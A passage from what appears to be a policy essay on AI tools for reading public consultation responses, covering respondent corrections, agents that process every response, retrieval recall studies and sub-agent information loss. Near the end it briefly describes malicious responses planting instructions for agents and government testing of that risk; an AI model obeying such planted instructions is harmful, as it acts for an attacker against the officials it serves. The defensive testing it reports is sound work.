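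The Habermas Machine's round of criticism moved statements slightly closer to the minority. That is an encouraging precedent, but a large consultation would be harder to manage than a group of five. If 3% of 10,000 respondents objected and an official spent five minutes on each objection, the work would take 25 hours. Campaigns could also send thousands of objections, so the ministry should ask what the record left out instead of inviting people to repeat their position.

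In meetings, participants can correct the AI's interpretation immediately. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch product that transcribes small-group conversations and identifies themes while people are still in the room to challenge and refine them. Consultation Guru also points out that this cannot make an unrepresentative group representative.

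Letting respondents correct the summary can restore lost information and give them a hearing, provided that a person with influence over the decision considers their objections. If a model answers the objections automatically, respondents get only an acknowledgement.

### AI agents that process every response

An AI agent is a language model that can take several steps towards a goal, such as searching files, opening documents and checking a claim. It could process every response about the platform gate, find the engineer's warning, look up the lock in the manufacturer's manual, and ask an official to contact her. Consult cost little to use in the water review, which suggests that processing the responses need not be expensive, though investigating claims would cost more.

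Agents are already suited to following up a single claim. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes an agent that had to translate a sentence using a 19,000-line grammar book. It searched for a word from the sentence and read a 36-line passage around it. An agent could search the gate's manual for "power failure" in the same way. But this approach is less useful for finding an unknown danger, because the agent has to know what to search for.

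Search can miss most of the relevant passages when the task is to find all of them. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on questions such as how many papers in a collection applied to law, with the relevant passages hidden among more than 16,000 passages. Existing agents that used GPT-4o mini retrieved less than 5% of the relevant passages. The team's own agent retrieved 21% with the same model and 49% with Gemini 3 Flash. Agents often discarded useful passages early and did not keep track of what they had discarded.

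Current models are much stronger than these, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. A ministry can also avoid the search problem by having the agent process every response. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that divides a long text among sub-agents, which together can process all of it.

Information can still disappear between the sub-agents and the main agent. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a sub-agent returns only its answer, not the text it read, to the agent that gave it the task. If the main agent asks only about cost, a sub-agent might read the warning about the lock and leave it out. The instructions should therefore also ask for any fact that could change the decision, with a quotation from the text.

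An AI agent can leave a detailed record of its actions. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an agent that examined a collection of web pages with a limited budget for opening documents. The system logged every action. In one run, the agent also saw fragments of text through a tool meant for counting, so it had read more than the number of opened documents suggested. A ministry relying on such a log would need to record all the text the agent received.

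Agents also create a security risk because a malicious response could contain instructions for them. The Department for Transport is already testing whether such responses can influence CAT. An agent that can send messages or search the web needs stricter limits, since it could act on the instructions.

No published test appears to have compared AI agents with officials at reading every response to a consultation and investigating the important claims. Researchers could run one on an old consultation, checking whether the agent found the arguments that changed the proposal and how many false leads it produced.

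If agents do well in such tests, a ministry will no longer have to choose between counting themes and searching every response for important details. Its staff could spend their time reading the responses the agent selected, along with a random sample of the rest. Respondents would still depend on an official to listen to them, which in the engineer's case could mean phoning her to ask about the lock.
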